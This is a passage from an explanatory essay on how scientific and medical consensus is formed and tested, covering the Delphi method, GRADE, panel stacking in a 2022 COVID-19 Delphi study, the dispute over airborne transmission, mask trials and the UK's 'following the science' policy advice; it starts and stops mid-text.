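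Solomon also doubts that discussion is the best way to learn what a group knows. She cites studies in which discussion made groups more extreme, and prefers to combine judgements people have formed independently. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas cites other studies in which public discussion moved people towards the truth.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, combines private judgement with feedback from the group. A typical study has four steps:

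1. The organisers recruit a panel, draft statements and decide what level of agreement will count as consensus.
2. Each panellist rates every statement anonymously and can comment on it.
3. The organisers report the ratings and comments to the panel, then reword or drop some statements.
4. The panel rates the revised statements, often over two or three rounds, and the organisers publish those that reach the threshold.

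Anonymity is supposed to stop senior members from dominating. A review of guideline panels, cited in *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* (Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues, 2024), found that chairs and co-chairs dominate discussion, while less influential members such as patients contribute less than 5 per cent of it.

Organisers set the threshold for consensus themselves. *Recommendations for the recognition, diagnosis, and management of long COVID* required 90 per cent agreement because there was so little evidence to rely on, but counted "neither agree nor disagree" as agreement. Counting those answers as disagreement would have put three of the 35 recommendations below 90 per cent, though still above 75 per cent.

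Agreement usually rises from round to round. In a Canadian study, *Prioritization of public health financing, organization, and workforce transformation*, two of nine propositions reached consensus at first, then four, then six. In *Prophylaxis Strategies for SARS‐CoV‐2 Infection in Adults With Hematological Malignancies*, a panel of nine voters in Saudi Arabia initially reached the 80 per cent threshold on 11 of 27 statements. The panel then met online, removed four statements, added one and revised the others. In the final vote, 23 of the 24 statements had unanimous support.

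Agreement can rise between rounds because panellists learned from one another, because they gave in to the majority, or because the organisers replaced a disputed statement with a milder one. The final percentage does not show which of these happened. The first-round results are a better guide to how far the panellists agreed independently, because only in that round had they not yet seen one another's answers.

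Some papers that claim a consensus use no recognisable procedure. *Consensus methods in patellofemoral pain* reviewed 22 papers about a common knee complaint and found no identifiable method in nine. Fourteen disclosed neither conflicts of interest nor funding.

### GRADE

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for developing advice from studies. The World Health Organization uses it, and the US vaccine advisory committee adopted it in 2010. A panel first specifies the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. Reviewers then search systematically for relevant studies and rate the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low.

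Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are at risk of bias, contradict one another, are imprecise or address a somewhat different question, or if unpublished results appear to be missing. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

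The panel decides separately whether its recommendation is strong or weak, based on the certainty of the evidence and also on the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and cost. A recommendation can therefore be weak even when certainty is high, as when trials have precisely measured a drug's small benefit but many patients would not think it worth the side effects. More rarely, a panel makes a strong recommendation on poor evidence. For example, it may strongly recommend reversing the effect of a blood thinner in a patient who is bleeding into the brain, because the patient could otherwise die.

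GRADE would have exposed the weakness in the 1992 advice on hormone therapy, because the observational evidence behind it would have started with a rating of low. Reviewers using GRADE normally raise a rating for a large effect only if the risk is at least halved, and the apparent reduction in heart disease was smaller than that. The evidence on smoking and lung cancer would also have started at low, but reviewers would have raised its rating because the effect was large and increased with the number of cigarettes smoked.

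Kepp and colleagues cite research suggesting that panels working without a systematic review are three to five times as likely to give misleading advice as panels that use one. That research looked at strong recommendations made on weak evidence, so it is evidence that panels were overconfident, not that their advice turned out to be wrong.

### Do strict rules make diversity unnecessary?

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga proposes three criteria for a trustworthy consensus procedure. The panel should consider all the available evidence (inclusivity), the procedure should limit how differently people can assess the same evidence (constraint), and the panel should judge the evidence by several relevant standards (evidential complexity). GRADE does fairly well on all three. A Delphi study may meet none of them, because panellists can rate statements without reading any studies.

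Stegenga accepts that socially diverse groups are more likely to achieve inclusivity and evidential complexity, but he denies that diversity is necessary in principle. He thinks more rigorous methods can stop people from interpreting the evidence too freely, and that too much diversity makes this constraint harder to achieve. Miller disagrees and thinks diversity is needed to provide that constraint.

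Rules can reduce differences between panellists but are less effective against a bias that every panellist shares. Suppose every member of a heart panel performs the operation under review, and a trial shows that it does not help. They might all decide that the trial enrolled the wrong kind of patient and lower its rating for that reason. GRADE allows this, and an outsider would be more likely to object. Miller has the stronger case as long as the rules leave room for judgement.

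### Hidden disagreement and minority reports

A panel can also hide disagreements that its members know about. Beatty calls the agreed position "jointly accepted", meaning that the members let it stand as the group's view even if some would have written something else. The 1956 radiation panel, for example, had to choose between agreeing on a maximum acceptable dose and reporting accurately how far its members disagreed.

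Panellists sometimes disagree because they apply different standards. *There Is No One Truth*, an interview study of German COVID-19 advisory committees, quotes a member on whether officials could require children to wear masks. The member saw little medical problem and perhaps more of a psychological one, and said the ethical answer depended on one's ethics. A one-line recommendation on masks would not show which of these considerations had been decisive.

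The meta-consensus that Beatty and Moore recommend would let a panel report such disagreements openly. They add that deliberation is better when some members are genuinely committed to a dissenting view. The philosopher Haixin Dang recommends that panels without a consensus publish a minority report alongside the majority's, much as appeal court judges publish dissents.

A minority report gives the reasons panel members disagree, which a percentage doesn't show. Its main risk is that a lobby group will quote it as though opinion were evenly divided. Publishing the number of members behind each report would make that harder.

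### The COVID-19 Delphi study

*A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat* (Lazarus, Romero and colleagues, 2022) used the Delphi method on an unusually large scale. Four co-chairs assembled a core group of 40 people from 25 countries, 29 of whom they already knew well. The core group nominated other experts through their professional networks, then looked for researchers who had published on COVID-19 in countries they had missed.

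Lazarus and colleagues invited 696 people and asked them to join only if they considered their expertise relevant. The final panel had 386 members, 55 per cent of those invited, from 112 countries and territories. The researchers estimate the response rate at 82 per cent by counting only people who had started the first survey.

The core group drafted the opening statements from literature published up to January 2022. They did not conduct a formal systematic review because there were too many studies. The panel then voted in three rounds between February and April: on statements in the first, on revised statements and draft recommendations in the second, and on final versions of both in the third. An item reached consensus if at least 67 per cent of those who felt qualified to answer agreed or somewhat agreed.

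All 41 statements and 57 recommendations passed. Average agreement with the statements was 89 per cent in the first round, 90 in the second and 96 in the third. About a fifth of the panel did not answer the final survey, so some of the increase may reflect who dropped out. The lenient threshold made little difference, since 93 of the 98 items would have passed even if only "agree" had counted. Support nevertheless varied with the kind of claim:

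| Item, in brief | Agree | Somewhat agree | Disagree or somewhat disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virus is airborne and riskiest in poorly ventilated indoor spaces | 92% | 8% | under 1% |
| All countries should combine vaccination with other prevention measures, treatment and financial incentives ("vaccines-plus") | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| Governments may override a person's choice not to be vaccinated if the risk to others is severe enough | 68% | 24% | 9% |
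| People capable of making decisions have the right to decide about vaccination | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Governments should consider economic incentives to raise vaccination rates | 57% | 25% | 18% |

At least three-quarters of the respondents must have accepted both statements about individual choice. The two are compatible because a right can have limits, but a government that required vaccination and a protester who opposed it could each cite the panel. Lazarus and colleagues did publish the ratings for every item and discuss the main disagreements in a separate section.

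### The charge of panel stacking

Kepp and more than 60 co-authors, including the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, accuse the study of panel stacking, which means recruiting people who favour a particular view. They searched for panellists' names in 11 open letters, articles and membership lists that they associate with "Zero-COVID", the aim of eliminating the virus. They found 14 of the 40 core members and 73 of the 367 panellists who had agreed to be named. Only two of the 73 had disclosed such a connection, although *Nature* requires authors to declare unpaid membership of advocacy groups.

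The surgeon David Gorski replied on the blog Science-Based Medicine. He accepts that organisers can stack a panel, but objects that Kepp and colleagues attack this panel's members rather than its method. He also considers the supposedly extreme groups moderate, since they called for measures such as better ventilation, good masks and fairer access to vaccines. He accuses the critics of stacking their own author list with opponents of conventional pandemic measures. Five of the critics declared that they had signed the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter against lockdowns.

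Gorski is right that "Zero-COVID" is a loose label. Of the 73 panellists, 41 had signed a letter calling for a vaccines-plus strategy, which does not necessarily mean elimination. But the panel ranked vaccines-plus third among its 57 recommendations, and readers should have known that so many panellists had already campaigned for it. The accusation of hypocrisy does not resolve this problem, because a commentary's authors can all share an opinion when they are presenting their own argument, whereas the Delphi study presented its panel as a diverse body of experts.

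But the advocates' votes cannot explain the result. If all 73 had answered the final survey and supported vaccines-plus, removing them would reduce agreement only from 96 to about 95 per cent. The advocates could have had more influence through the core group, which drafted the statements and nominated most of the panel. Kepp and colleagues do not show how much difference this made. Measuring it would require comparing the results with those of a panel recruited differently.

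They also criticise the panel for never using words such as "lockdown", "learning loss" or "tradeoff" in the final text. This is a crude test, because one recommendation makes a judgement about trade-offs without using the word. It would have governments consider broad restrictions on civil liberties only if a dangerous variant coincided with waning immunity or resistance to vaccines. But the panel did not weigh the drawbacks of particular measures against their benefits, as a GRADE panel would have been required to do.

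Kepp and colleagues want panels to start from a systematic review, disclose advocacy and explain how they avoided stacking. They also suggest including people such as teachers and families on complex questions. Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt. Excluding advocates is harder to justify, because by 2022 many of the people who knew most about COVID-19 had taken a public position on how to deal with it. Organisers could instead draw panellists at random from everyone who has published on the question, which would stop them from favouring people they know. But a list of 98 items ranging from ventilation to vaccine patents would require a separate draw for almost every topic.

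## Why did health authorities resist the view that COVID-19 is airborne?

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It called the opposite view misinformation. Two years later, almost everyone on the COVID-19 Delphi panel agreed that the virus is airborne.

The WHO thought that the virus spread mainly on contaminated surfaces and in droplets, which an infected person coughs or sneezes out and which fall to the ground within a metre or two. Airborne transmission means inhaling the virus in aerosols, particles light enough to float. Distance, handwashing and plastic screens are the natural precautions against droplets, but people indoors need ventilation and close-fitting masks against aerosols, even when they are well apart.

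In July 2020, Morawska and Milton asked health authorities to recognise airborne spread. Their appeal, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, had the backing of 239 scientists from 32 countries. According to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage, the WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing.

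Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, and Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), in *How did we get here*, traced how the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then changed their wording:

| Date | Body | Position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | WHO | Airborne spread is possible but unlikely, except during certain medical procedures |
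| September 2020 | CDC | Accepts airborne spread on its website, then removes the statement three days later |
| October 2020 | CDC | Begins to use the words "airborne" and "aerosol" |
| November 2020 | WHO | Promotes ventilation, without explaining the change |
| 30 April 2021 | WHO | Aerosols are an important route, though it avoids the word "airborne" |
| 7 May 2021 | CDC | Inhaling aerosols is an important route |
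| December 2021 | WHO | One web page calls airborne spread important at both short and long range |

Jimenez and colleagues complain that neither body publicised these changes. In April 2024 a WHO report on terminology replaced the terms "droplets" and "aerosols" with "infectious respiratory particles", which covers every size. It distinguished inhaling the particles, at any distance, from having them land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth. According to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA 2025), the report attributed some of the confusion to disciplines using "airborne" in different ways. Many infection control specialists reserved the word for diseases such as measles, which can infect people in another room. Part of the dispute was therefore about words, but protecting someone from inhaling aerosols a metre away still requires different measures from protecting them against droplets.

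### The 5-micrometre error

Official guidance counted particles wider than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets and smaller ones as aerosols. This put the boundary in the wrong place by a factor of about 20. The speed v at which a small sphere falls through still air is

v = ρgd² / 18μ

where d is its diameter, ρ its density, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the viscosity of air. A particle 5 micrometres wide takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. One 100 micrometres wide falls 400 times as fast and lands in about five seconds. Even half an hour is an underestimate of how long the smaller particle stays up, because the air in an occupied room moves at several centimetres a second and the particle falls at less than a millimetre a second.

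In 1934, the engineer William Wells correctly calculated that respiratory droplets larger than about 100 micrometres reach the ground before they dry out, while smaller ones dry out first and leave a floating residue. Randall and colleagues traced the citations in WHO and CDC guidance, often back to Wells's 1934 papers, which do not mention 5 micrometres.

The smaller figure, 5 micrometres, came from research on lungs. In the 1930s and 1940s, specialists in workplace health found that only particles of up to about that size reached the deepest parts of the lung, where tuberculosis has to start. In 1962 researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three a month caught the disease, but none did in a second group whose air had passed under ultraviolet light. Tuberculosis became the model of an airborne disease, and Randall and colleagues think guideline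 writers then confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. They found no document that explicitly makes this connection, so it remains an inference, though a convincing one. The virus that causes COVID-19 can also infect the nose and throat, so particles much larger than 5 micrometres can carry it.

A second, older mistake began with Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, who argued in 1910 that most infections pass by contact or by spray at close quarters. He had a practical reason to play down airborne infection, since he found it impossible to teach people to avoid contact while they feared the air. His followers treated the ease of catching a disease at close range as proof that droplets carried it. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who exhales them, much as cigarette smoke is thickest near the smoker.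 Both theories predict more infection at close range, so the observation has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and doesn't favor either theory.

Studies of military barracks found that reducing crowding reduced illness. Alexander Langmuir, the CDC's first chief of epidemiology, took this as evidence that droplets spread the illness, because he expected distance to make no difference to an airborne disease. Health authorities classified measles and chickenpox as droplet diseases until the 1980s, when they could no longer explain away infections between people who had never shared a room.

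### The evidence for spread through the air

On 10 March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, met for a two-and-a-half-hour rehearsal. One of them had cold-like symptoms. The county's public health department later counted 53 cases, 33 confirmed by tests and 20 probable. Two of the singers died.

Researchers measure airborne doses in quanta. A person who inhales q quanta has a 1 − e⁻q probability of being infected, so one quantum gives a 63 per cent chance. If the singer with symptoms infected 52 of the other 60, or 87 per cent, they must have inhaled an average of about two quanta each. *Probable aerosol transmission of SARS‐CoV‐2 in a poorly ventilated courtroom* cites an estimate that the source emitted about 970 quanta an hour. That calculation assumes that all the infections were airborne, so it can't prove that they were. The county's investigators noted that the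 singers had sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs. But droplets and chairs would have had to spread the virus remarkably efficiently to infect almost everyone in one evening.

Seating plans are a better test of whether the virus is airborne than the number of cases. On a bus in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, 24 of 68 passengers caught the virus during a 100-minute trip, and where they sat made no significant difference. If droplets had spread the virus, they should mostly have infected people sitting near the source.

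In April 2021 the primary care researcher Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues collected the arguments in the *Lancet*, in *Ten scientific reasons in support of airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2*:

1. Superspreading events, such as the choir outbreak, fit airborne spread better than droplets.
2. Guests in neighbouring rooms of quarantine hotels infected one another without meeting.
3. People without symptoms, who were not coughing or sneezing, caused at least a third of infections.
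4. The virus spread much more indoors than outdoors, and ventilation reduced its spread.
5. Hospital staff caught it despite wearing equipment designed to stop droplets.
6. Researchers found live virus in the air.
7. They found traces of it in hospital air filters and ducts.
8. Infected animals passed it to others in separate cages connected only by an air duct.
9. No study had provided strong or consistent evidence against airborne spread.
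10. There was little evidence that droplets or surfaces were the main route.

The hotel and animal findings are the hardest to reconcile with the droplet theory, because a droplet that falls within two metres cannot go around a corner or along a duct. The traces in filters are weaker evidence, because they may not have been infectious. The last two items are gaps in the case for other routes. Together, the evidence is more strongly consilient than the evidence for hormone therapy was, because a flaw in the animal experiments would not explain what happened in the hotels. The evidence does not show what share of infections were airborne.

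Sceptics reasonably pointed out that COVID-19 was much less contagious than measles, which is airborne, and that many people shared rooms with a patient without falling ill. Jimenez and colleagues reply that tuberculosis is also airborne and even less contagious than COVID-19. They add that infected people differ enormously in how much virus they exhale, so one may infect nobody in a small room while another infects most of a choir.

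### Committees, standards of proof and costs

Infection control specialists dominated the groups that advised the WHO. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* reports that most members of the WHO's expert group on preventing COVID-19 infection were hospital clinicians trained in evidence-based medicine. Randall and colleagues say that the WHO's infection control committee had several experts on handwashing but none on airborne transmission. Many such specialists work in modern hospitals, where good ventilation removes much of the airborne virus, so their experience may have led them to underestimate the risk from the air in a restaurant or an old ward.

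The committee members' training affected which evidence they took seriously. Evidence-based medicine ranks trials above reasoning from mechanisms, for good reasons, as the peanut advice showed. But nobody had run trials showing that droplets spread the virus, and one review found no direct evidence of large droplets transmitting any disease. So the committees were also relying on a mechanism, one that physicists knew was wrong in an important detail.

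Jimenez and colleagues also describe a double standard of proof. When the WHO commissioned a systematic review of airborne transmission, the reviewers considered only whether researchers had captured live virus from the air. Nobody had captured the live pathogen from the air for measles or tuberculosis, which everyone accepts as airborne. The WHO published no equivalent review of the evidence for droplets. Because droplets were the default explanation, a lack of conclusive evidence always favoured the existing guidance.

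Accepting that the virus was airborne would also have been expensive. Hospitals would have needed respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles) for far more staff, and governments would have had to improve ventilation in schools and public buildings. Handwashing and distancing left most of the effort to individuals. Jimenez and colleagues think that officials feared the budgetary and legal consequences, and that some wanted to avoid embarrassment after calling the airborne theory misinformation. They quote an unnamed government adviser who privately wanted an approach that would "allow [us] to save face".

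The claims about motives have weaker support than the other explanations. Anyone can check who sat on a committee or what a review counted as evidence, but the claims about motives rest largely on who stood to lose and on one anonymous remark. They also come from people involved in the dispute. Morawska and Greenhalgh both co-authored Jimenez's history. An honest committee with the same training and default assumption could have made the same mistake even if no one had stood to lose from accepting airborne transmission.

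### The British authorities' defence and the inquiry's verdict

UKHSA defended the British guidance in its closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. It argued that officials facing a new virus sensibly began with what scientists knew about similar ones, and that early Chinese research had found insufficient evidence of airborne spread. It said officials recognised from the outset that airborne spread was possible but did not know how much it contributed to transmission. It added that the evidence accumulated gradually and did not become clear at any single moment. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry in 2024 that it was still uncertain whether aerosols were the main route.

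The argument from similar viruses is weaker than it sounds. The COVID-19 virus's closest relatives that had caused serious human disease were the SARS and MERS viruses, and Jimenez and colleagues note that the WHO itself describes the SARS virus as airborne. UKHSA says the earliest British guidance on COVID-19 drew on these two diseases and recommended FFP3 respirators, the highest of the usual European grades. Officials relaxed this recommendation in March 2020. Susan Hopkins, UKHSA's chief medical adviser, denied that a shortage of respirators had influenced the guidance.

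UKHSA's argument about the harms of precaution is stronger. Respirators can cause skin ulcers and dehydration, and they make it harder to talk to patients with dementia. Putting one on before resuscitating someone can cause a dangerous delay.

The agency also denies that the UK Infection Prevention and Control Cell, which wrote the guidance from spring 2020, suffered from groupthink. It compares the cell to three judges who weigh the evidence and deliver a single judgment, and says that a group suffering from groupthink would not change its views when new evidence appeared. There was some dissent. BBC News' *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* quotes minutes from 22 December 2020 in which Colin Brown, of the agency that preceded UKHSA, told colleagues that "our understanding of aerosol transmission has changed". He favoured a precautionary move to FFP3 masks, but the published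 guidance did not follow his advice. Courts usually publish dissenting opinions, whereas hospital staff who read the guidance could not have known that anyone on the cell disagreed.

Views changed slowly. An expert panel set up in February 2021 to examine airborne transmission concluded with high confidence in July 2022 that the evidence supported it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in March 2026. Its *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the initial guidance "flawed" because it assumed contact transmission and did not properly consider how far the virus also spread through the air. The inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* calls for a guidance body that includes experts in the science of viral transmission. It says the body should allow for every plausible route until there is enough evidence to rule one out, and should explain its reasons.

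The Covid-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance (CATA), which campaigned for better protection of health workers, says the report vindicates its main objectives. The published summary supports CATA's complaint about the guidance but does not state that airborne spread was the main route, which UKHSA still disputes. Under the new rule, the next committee will also face the hard decision of how much to spend on protection against a route that is only plausible.

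### Whose consensus was it?

In early 2020 most infection control specialists agreed that COVID-19 spread mainly through droplets, while many aerosol scientists rejected that view. An outsider would have seen a consensus with some dissent from other disciplines if they regarded infection control as the relevant field, but a dispute if they also included aerosol science.

Which description was right depends on the exact claim. Aerosol physicists study how far particles travel, and they were close to agreement. Virologists study how long the virus survives in those particles, epidemiologists study who catches the disease and where, and clinical researchers test what protects people. The claim "COVID-19 is not airborne" depended on several of these fields, but the agreement behind it came mainly from epidemiologists and clinical researchers. On the physics, agreement among infection specialists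 who had learned the 5-micrometre rule from the same textbooks was little stronger as evidence than one specialist's opinion.

Even without knowing which side was right, the WHO could have discovered that the people who agreed lacked the varied training that makes a shared error less likely, and that the threshold they relied on often appeared in the literature without a source. An objection from the field that studies the disputed mechanism should also count for more than one from an unrelated field, such as a physicist's doubt that vaccines produce antibodies.

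Evidence from the inquiry's own experts shows why neither physics nor clinical practice was enough on its own. The inquiry commissioned a report on each: *An expert report on the physical sciences underpinning Covid-19 transmission* (Beggs, 2024) and *Infection prevention and control* (Shin, Gould and Warne, 2024). In evidence, Beggs, a bioengineer, argued that the virus spread predominantly through the air and that officials should have recognised the risk early. Warne, a clinician, agreed with UKHSA that no high-quality evidence showed that FFP3 masks protected staff against COVID-19 better than surgical ones. Both can be right, because physics can show that a respirator stops more particles, but not how many infections it prevents among tired people who take it off to eat.

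### Masks for the public

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that they were "NOT effective" in protecting the public and that health workers needed them. Both statements could be true if masks only help trained people or those in close contact with the sick, but many people concluded that he was protecting the supply. The CDC recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April, citing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. On 5 June the WHO recommended masks in places where the virus was widespread and people could not keep apart, while acknowledging that it had no high-quality direct evidence for their general use.

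Both bodies changed their advice before anyone had published a randomised trial of masks against COVID-19. The lack of trials was not evidence that masks worked or that they were useless, but officials had new reasons to think masks might help, and masks were cheap.

Three large trials in the community have since reported:

| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | With masks | Without | Relative effect (95% interval) |
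|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANMASK-19, Denmark, 2020 | 4,862 adults, advised or not advised to wear surgical masks outside the home | Infection within a month | 1.8% | 2.1% | 18% lower odds (46% lower to 23% higher) |
| Bangladesh, 2021 | 342,183 adults in 600 villages, with or without free masks and promotion | Symptoms plus antibodies to the virus | 0.68% | 0.76% | 9% lower (18% lower to no difference) |
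| Norway, 2024 | 4,647 adults, asked or not asked to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks | Self-reported respiratory symptoms | 8.9% | 12.2% | 29% lower odds (42% to 13% lower) |

The Danish trial was too small to answer most people's question about masks. Its designers wanted to detect a halving of the risk of infection. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction of a fifth, from 2 per cent to 1.6 per cent, they would have needed about 35,000 people. Fewer than half of those in the mask group said they had worn masks exactly as instructed. The trial also measured only whether masks protect the wearer, not whether they protect other people.

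The Bangladeshi trial could capture both effects because it randomised whole villages. Promoting masks raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent. The benefit was clearer for surgical masks than for cloth masks, whose apparent benefit could be due to chance. But the result is fragile. A reanalysis by Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht found almost equal numbers of confirmed cases, 1,086 in the villages with promotion and 1,106 in the others. The rates differed mainly because staff, who knew which villages had promotion, had enrolled about 9 per cent more people there. In the Norwegian trial, participants knew whether they were wearing masks, which could have affected how they reported symptoms such as a runny nose. That trial found no significant effect on COVID-19 itself.

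In January 2023 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, updated its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. Tom Jefferson and his co-authors pooled trials of masks in the community and concluded that wearing them "probably makes little or no difference". The relative risk was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09) for illness resembling flu or COVID-19, and 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) for laboratory-confirmed infections. Only one of the six trials behind the second figure, a Danish trial, was about COVID-19, and most of the others were about influenza.

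Jefferson told an interviewer that there was "just no evidence" that masks make any difference, and newspaper columnists reported that masks don't work. In March Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading "inaccurate and misleading". She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

She was right about the laboratory results. An interval from 0.72 to 1.42 includes both a 28 per cent reduction, which would matter a great deal in an epidemic, and a 42 per cent increase, so these results aren't good evidence either way. Evidence of no effect would need a narrow interval around 1. The interval for illness comes closer to this, since it counts against any reduction of more than about 16 per cent from the kind of promotion the trials tested. Calling the review "inconclusive" therefore slightly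 understates its findings, but they fall far short of showing that masks don't work. None of these figures measures the effect of a well-fitted mask on somebody who wears it all the time.

Officials also made the opposite mistake of claiming more than the evidence supported. In September 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told a Senate committee that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine, although no trial had come close to showing this.

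The same distinction applies to the British dispute over respirators. A trial published in 2022 assigned 1,009 health workers to surgical masks or to N95 respirators, the American grade just below FFP3. About 10.5 per cent of the surgical mask group caught COVID-19, compared with 9.3 per cent of the respirator group. The confidence interval for the risk with surgical masks ran from 23 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher than with respirators. UKHSA could truthfully say that there was no good evidence that respirators were better, but a nurse would have been wrong to conclude from this that surgical masks were just as safe.

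## Can scientific agreement settle what a government should do?

When a trial fails to show whether respirators protect nurses better than surgical masks, hospitals still have to decide whether to buy respirators. A larger trial would reduce the uncertainty about infections, but managers would still have to decide how much money and discomfort one avoided infection is worth. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that facts alone do not establish what anyone ought to do. An argument for a policy also needs a premise about which outcomes are better, and agreement about the facts cannot supply it.

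Suppose two ministers both accept estimates that closing every school for a term would prevent 500 deaths, mostly among people over 70, and that a million children would each lose two months of learning. One minister counts lives and closes the schools, while the other counts years of life, or gives priority to the poorest children, and keeps the schools open. Neither has made a factual mistake that an epidemiologist could correct. Of the four claims contained in "the science says close the schools", only the recommendation requires a judgement about how to weigh these outcomes, but a minister cannot act without making that judgement.

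The argument matters less when everyone's values support the same policy. If chlorinating the water supply prevents cholera cheaply and harms almost nobody, people with very different priorities will all want it, and the facts practically settle the question. Pandemic restrictions were harder to decide on because the people they burdened were often not those who gained most.

### Inductive risk

Values also affect how much evidence scientists should require before they assert something. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, weighed by the harm each error would do. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the more serious a mistake would be, the surer scientists need to be. *Inconvenient Truth and Inductive Risk in Covid-19 Science* (Lichtenstein, 2022) repeats his example of two companies. One needs stronger evidence to say that its drug has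 no lethal side effects than the other needs to say that its belt buckles won't break, because being wrong about the drug would be worse.

For school closures, the hypothesis might be that open schools will greatly speed up the epidemic. A government can make two mistakes about it:

| Error | Main costs | Who mostly bears them |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the hypothesis and close schools, when they add little to the spread | Lost learning, isolation, parents' lost earnings | Children, especially poor ones, and working parents |
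| Reject the hypothesis and keep schools open, when they drive the spread | Infections, deaths, overfull hospitals | Older and chronically ill people, and school staff |

Let L be the net loss from closing schools needlessly, D the net loss from wrongly keeping them open, and p the probability that the hypothesis is true. Closing the schools has the lower expected loss when

p > L / (L + D)

If D is nine times as large as L, the government should close schools once the probability passes 10 per cent. If L is three times as large as D, it should wait until the probability passes 75 per cent. Epidemiologists who agree on the evidence and all put the probability at 30 per cent could therefore still disagree about closing schools.

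The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report the probability and let others choose the threshold. This is good advice for a committee, but it does not remove values altogether. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, pointed out that scientists face the same trade-off earlier in their work, for example when they decide whether a borderline slide of rat liver shows a tumour. A strict rule for counting tumours will miss some dangerous chemicals, while a loose rule will lead scientists to classify some safe chemicals as dangerous, and the choice affects any probability they later report.

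Lichtenstein worries that officials could use this reasoning to excuse misleading the public. In February 2020 Anthony Fauci, the best-known scientist advising the White House, said Americans had "absolutely no reason whatsoever to wear a mask". He later explained that officials had feared a shortage for health workers. Lichtenstein argues that only harms that result from a claim being mistaken should affect how much evidence it requires. People might have hoarded masks whether or not masks worked, so the danger of hoarding did not justify demanding more evidence that they worked. Fauci could have responded to that danger by asking people to leave masks for hospitals, without playing down their benefits.

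### "Following the science" in Britain

British ministers often spoke as though scientists had already made the value judgements for them. They used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). Their scientific advice came mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a group of researchers and officials that advises ministers in a crisis.

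Hallett concludes that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions. Whitty called the idea "a misunderstanding, and potentially a misleading one", because economic, social and practical considerations had rightly influenced ministers too. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that it "elided the advice with the policy". The prime minister, Boris Johnson, told the inquiry that he had seen the limits of the phrase by 28 February, but his government kept using it. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, defended it because scientists advised and politicians then decided. He was right about who decided, but people who heard the phrase could not tell what else the politicians had weighed.

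The public could not check the science for themselves, because the government did not publish the minutes of all meetings of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) until 29 May 2020, more than two months into the first lockdown. The political scientist Paul Cairney argues in *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy* (2021) that when ministers referred to "the science", they in practice meant "our scientists", because they relied on SAGE and ignored or excluded many other sources.

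SAGE wrote its minutes as a consensus statement and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on its modelling subgroup, thought that presenting a single view would limit the options ministers considered. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, feared that ministers who received a range of opinions would ask their top advisers which one to believe, and so end up relying on one person. Hallett sides mostly with Van-Tam but wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and to explain the main uncertainties. Van-Tam's argument is a good reason to give ministers a central view, but it does not justify leaving out a sentence saying that several members disagreed.

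Ministers also lacked much of the information they needed to weigh the harms. SAGE's remit excluded economics, and no equivalent body advised on it. The Treasury's chief economic adviser told the inquiry that officials had no estimate of how any lockdown, or the lack of one, would affect jobs or economic activity. In September 2020 the Treasury called a proposed short lockdown "catastrophic" in a briefing that did not analyse the economic effects of letting infections rise. The following month Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

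### When advice becomes a recommendation

The philosopher Jonathan Birch compared what SAGE's members said about their role with what they wrote. Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, distinguishes two kinds of advice. Normatively light advice describes what each option would probably achieve and endorses none of them. Normatively heavy advice tells the government which option to choose. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London and a member of SAGE, told Parliament in March 2020 that the group "does not recommend policy". Birch finds that this was mostly true until the end of February and then stopped being true:

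| Date in 2020 | Source | Wording or advice |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | SAGE draft paper | Whether to start with strict measures or add them gradually "is a political decision" |
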